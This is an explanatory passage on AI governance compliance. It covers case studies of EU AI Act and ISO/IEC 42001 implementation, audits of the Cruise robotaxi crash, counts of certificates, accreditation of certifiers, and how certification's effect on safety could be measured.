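Interviewers could get better evidence by asking about particular projects instead of the law in general. They could ask a team which requests its managers refused in the year before a clause took effect, which ones the managers approved in the year after, and what work the team dropped to make room. The answers would still depend on memory, but they could check them against budgets and the dates on old tickets.

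## Reports from inside companies certified for AI management

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how developers at a start-up worked through the EU AI Act. The start-up makes AI tools to train and support staff at industrial sites. Simon Jarvers was its AI governance officer and also a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, so he could watch colleagues write tickets instead of asking about them years later.

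The company had about ten people in development and related roles and held certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. None of its products counted as high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case a later one did.

Despite the certificates, the developers had little involvement in governance. Before the study, governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents colleagues rarely used. One action from the study was to tell the team about the risk management process the company already ran for ISO/IEC 42001. This suggests an auditor had approved a process that many of the people building the product barely knew.

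### From the Act to a list of tickets

Jarvers worked from the text of the Act because most of the harmonised standards that would add technical detail weren't ready. He left out duties that fall mainly on a company's leaders, such as allocating resources, and those involving outside checks, such as conformity assessment. He turned the rest into 14 requirements under six headings, and adapted the requirements to the company's work in two meetings with its chief technology officer (CTO).

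In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on the list. The company's leaders weren't willing to pay for more time. Jarvers held the workshop during a two-day planning session that was already scheduled, and an outside researcher helped run it.

The participants split into three groups, and each group took two headings. For every requirement, they wrote down what the team already did, what the product or the developers needed, and what the team could do next. An ordinary request for evidence covers only the first. All the participants then placed their 14 strategies on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until everyone agreed.

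| Heading | Requirements | Impact | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 4, including telling users that they are dealing with AI | High | Low |
| Human oversight and monitoring | 3, including instructions for use | High | Low |
| Performance evaluation | 4, including logging and cybersecurity | High | High |
| Technical documentation | 1 | Low | High |
| Data governance | 1 | Low | High |
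| Risk management | 1 | Low | High |

The placements are approximate because some strategies in the first two rows fell near the edge of their quadrant. Afterwards, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos turned the strategies into actions, agreed a 12-month plan with the CTO and entered the actions in the same ticket system as the team's other work.

The developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier. They saw technical documentation and formal risk management as box-ticking for auditors. Data governance ranked low partly because the company builds on other firms' models and doesn't train its own, so the team couldn't tell what the Act expected of it.

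The low rank of risk management fits poorly with the theory that planning clauses limit diversion. These developers looked for risks whenever they debugged or reviewed code, but they considered the formal process rigid and unconnected to that work. They apparently didn't see that the process could turn their unmapped work into mapped work.

However, the chart shows what the developers valued, which may differ from what reduces risk. "Impact" doesn't seem to have had a fixed meaning in the workshop, since the outside researcher's note sheet included a question about how participants defined it. A developer can more easily see the value of a log that explains a customer's complaint than of a risk assessment that might reveal a danger on a factory floor the developer has never visited.

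### What became of three requirements

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the actions for eight weeks.

| Requirement | Work done | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the steps of an AI workflow | About 32 hours | In use, but meets only part of the clause |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Checked the chatbot's name, icon and opening message | About 2 hours | No change to the product, and one new file recording the check |
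| Technical documentation | Interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system | About 8 hours | Covers part of what the Act requires |

Two developers installed the logging tool. A technical problem delayed them on the first day, and the CTO allowed only one more day because an important customer deadline was close. One engineer said that the team could now trace what had happened when a customer reported an error, instead of relying on the customer's description. This is the favourable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where one task makes another easier. But the team had already planned to install the tool for debugging, so it's unclear how much the Act added.

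The tool also leaves a gap, because Article 12 requires certain high-risk systems to record who verified a result, while the start-up's logs identify only the customer organisation. Identifying individuals would mean changing how users log in, and might conflict with their privacy.

The developers said the diagrams had "negligible" value beyond compliance and worried about keeping them up to date. The Act provides for a simplified documentation template for small companies, but the European Commission still hadn't published it 20 months after the law was enacted. A company that wrote full documentation in the meantime risked having to restructure it.

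The three actions took about 42 hours, and the developers thought only eight of those hours were of little use. The actions therefore diverted little of the team's time, if any. But Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos picked these three to illustrate different relationships between the law and the team's priorities, so the three may not be typical of the 14.

The full plan looks heavier on paperwork. For eight of the 14 requirements, the first action was to write, draw or update a document. Stress tests, penetration tests and scans of inputs for attacks came further down the list. Eight weeks was too short to tell whether the team reached them. If the team stopped after the first actions, it would have something to enter in nearly every row but very few new safeguards.

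### The surveys before and after

Participants filled in one survey before the workshop and another before they left the room. Both included the same eight statements about how governance relates to product quality. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos don't report the before and after scores, so the evidence that attitudes changed is written comments. One participant had come to see governance "less like a necessary evil". Another hadn't realised how much the team's own interests had in common with the law.

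These comments probably make the workshop look better than it was, because the surveys asked for names and the colleague who ran the workshop read the answers. It is harder to dismiss the less welcome finding that, after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality improvements for limited time and resources.

That supports one assumption behind diversion, that tasks compete for limited hours. It doesn't show that the hours came from unmapped safety work. The CTO's deadline suggests that the main competing work was for customers, and nobody recorded what the two developers would have built during their two days on the logging tool.

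The start-up also faced lighter demands than a firm whose product the Act treats as high-risk. Such a firm would have to produce more evidence and would have more to lose by failing to, so the clauses might influence its developers much more. Jarvers acknowledges that he had a professional stake in the project's success. The study didn't compare the team with a similar one that had no workshop, or measure whether the product became safer.

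### Starting with the systems a company already has

TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK, a logistics company, did the opposite and began with a table. In *TVS Sidekick*, Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe the company's work towards ISO/IEC 42001. They don't report that it had a certificate, so this is an account of preparing for one. The AI system is Sidekick, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents and code.

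TVS already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It mapped the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to these systems and marked three of eight areas for new work: AI risks, monitoring and continuous improvement. The other five, which included leadership, roles and training, needed less attention because the company's existing processes covered much of them.

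TVS saved effort on AI risks by building on a security process that already scored risks by likelihood and impact and named the people responsible. It added a library of research on AI risks, which staff can search using Sidekick itself.

The published table lists clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 but not 6.1.4, which requires a process for assessing an AI system's effects on people and society. The security standard has no clause 6.1.4, so someone who starts the mapping from the security system could easily miss it. The omission may just be a slip, since the table does include clause 8.4, on carrying out those assessments.

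The monitoring better illustrates what this order of work can leave out. TVS tracked the number of messages and users, response time and conversation length. From March to June 2025, the figures showed continued use, with average response times reaching 46 seconds on some days. These are reasonable measures for an office tool, and the company can use them as evidence under the clause on monitoring. But if Sidekick gave an employee a wrong answer about a safety procedure, these measures would not reveal the error.

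Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the usage figures as a starting point for measures of safety and performance, and mention incident-reporting channels and automated model evaluation as possible additions. The company also interviewed 24 members of its IT department, which it counted towards continuous improvement. Sixteen praised the assistant's ability to find information, while 13 said it lacked technical detail, especially about programs in an old language with little documentation. The interviews were part of the mapping, as the usage figures were, and they revealed a weakness that the figures couldn't.

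### Conformity and the Cruise crash

The gap between a sound management process and a safe product is easier to see when an AI system moves in the physical world. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to learn more from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of robots, driverless cars and similar machines. It breaks the standard's main clauses into 159 questions. For each one, an assessor judges whether the company conforms, then records which part of the system the answer concerns and how well established the practice is.

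They tried this on the public record of a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it. Cruise's remote staff couldn't intervene before the manoeuvre finished.

The public record on Cruise was detailed enough to answer 51 of the questions, and Surve and colleagues judged 50 of those answers to be nonconformities, so Cruise should not be cited as a company that conformed to the standard and was still unsafe. The count is lopsided because investigators write about what went wrong and rarely about routine work that went well.

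The case shows that an audit finding's grade reveals little about safety. Surve and colleagues rated two of the findings as major nonconformities, one about how Cruise communicated about the crash and the other about the software that made the car pull over. Better communication would have given officials a fuller account, but only a change to the car's behaviour could have kept it from pulling over. A company that wanted to close one major finding quickly might well choose the one about communication.

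The researchers had to invent an example of a company that mostly conforms. The fictional company, Meridian Robotics, has reliable emergency stops but doesn't monitor how its AI models perform in use. Its AI management system also excludes the network that carries stop commands. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or about 90%. Only 49 of those 143 answers reached the researchers' "high" level of assurance, which required an average of at least 2.5 out of 4 for monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system.

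That is 34%, and other ways of setting the threshold gave between 22% and 46%. The researchers wrote Meridian's documents, scored them and chose the threshold, so these figures can't show how common the gap is among real companies. Meridian also might not get a certificate, because seven of its answers were major nonconformities, which auditors normally require a company to correct first.

The invented company is more useful for showing what kind of work the standard covers. Surve and colleagues assigned 127 of the 159 questions to governance as a whole and only 32 to particular parts of the system, such as its sensors or control software. So an engineer who makes the control software safer has few rows to record that work in, unless the company's own risk assessment creates one.

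### Who holds the certificates

Few companies have been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, a training company, cites an estimate of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, put the number below 400 in *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release on LiveNews.co.nz announcing its own certificate. Both companies have a commercial interest in the standard, so these figures are rough.

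The ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates, is a better source, and its 2025 edition was the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports 1,611,729 valid certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, at the end of that year, and 739,390 for ISO 14001, on environmental management. *Infografia ISO Survey 2024 EN* (2025) lists 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 in the previous year's survey. Such counts can miss some certificates. For example, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, doesn't require certifiers to use the international database (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*).

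A certificate covers only the activities named in its scope. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate for four services: Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Customers of other AWS services would have to check whether it applies. Google and Microsoft are also certified for parts of their business, according to the think tank CEPA.

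The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists Anthropic, certified in January 2025, and IBM, certified for its Granite models, among AI developers. It calls Anthropic's certificate the first, although AWS had announced its own two months earlier.

AWS also reported that its first annual check, in November 2025, produced no findings, meaning the auditor recorded no problems with the management system in the areas it examined. This outcome isn't a test result for any of the four services.

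Aventra promises in a press release that its certificate will let customers "entirely bypass" months of vendor review "on day one". A customer that did so would rely on an examination of the supplier's processes instead of an examination of the product. The supplier's engineers would then face fewer awkward questions about the product and have one less reason to do work that the certificate doesn't cover.

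### Who checks the auditors

Private certifiers carry out the audits, and the companies they audit pay them. Accreditation is meant to keep the certifiers honest. A national body examines them much as they examine their clients, which might catch the kind of copied reports described in the Delve allegations.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for firms that certify AI management systems. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it adds to the general rules for such firms and is meant to ensure that certifiers are competent, consistent and reliable. It covers audit time, the choice of audit team, later checks and the withdrawal of certificates. A rule on audit time is useful because a certifier that competes on price is tempted to spend fewer days with each client.

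AWS and Anthropic both received their certificates before these rules existed. Accredited certifiers are new and scarce. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) announced Canada's first accredited certifier. According to BSI (2025), the UK's accreditation service approved BSI as its first in November 2025, though CEPA dates the approval to January 2026. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four by September 2026.

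### What a study of outcomes would compare

No published study appears to show whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification makes AI systems safer. Evidence is also lacking in the wider field. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects.

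Researchers have decades of certificates to study for older management standards. The main difficulty in judging their effect is that better-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose certified companies average four serious incidents a year before certification and three afterwards, while uncertified companies go from eight to seven over the same period. Both groups improved by one incident, so there is no sign that certification had any effect, although the later figures alone would suggest that it cuts incidents by more than half.

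One remedy is the kind of matching that Kwon and Johnson used for hospitals. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) applied it to nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to survive than their matches, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. It would be unfair to call this a failure, since ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, but it does show that a certificate can go with commercial success while doing little for safety.

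*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found a more encouraging result for ISO 14001. Among about 3,000 American industrial facilities, certified ones reduced their pollution more than the others, after accounting for their earlier records and for the chance that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. The study was possible because American facilities above a certain size must report many of their toxic emissions whether or not they are certified.

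Matching can't remove the problem completely. A company may seek a certificate in the year it hires a new head of safety, and the improvement may be due to the new head. It would help to look at companies that sought certification only because a large customer demanded it, since their timing depends less on their own plans.

Security researchers studying ISO/IEC 27001 could use public records of data breaches to compare certified and uncertified companies, although a certified company may detect and report more breaches, as in the hospital studies. AI has no comparable public record of harm that covers both groups.

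Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces incidents. If 400 certified companies each had a 1% chance of a serious AI incident in a given year, they would have about four incidents in total. Even if certification halved the risk, the difference between four and two could easily be due to chance. A researcher could learn more by matching companies that get certified with similar ones that don't, and having outsiders run the same tests on both groups' products before and after the certification.
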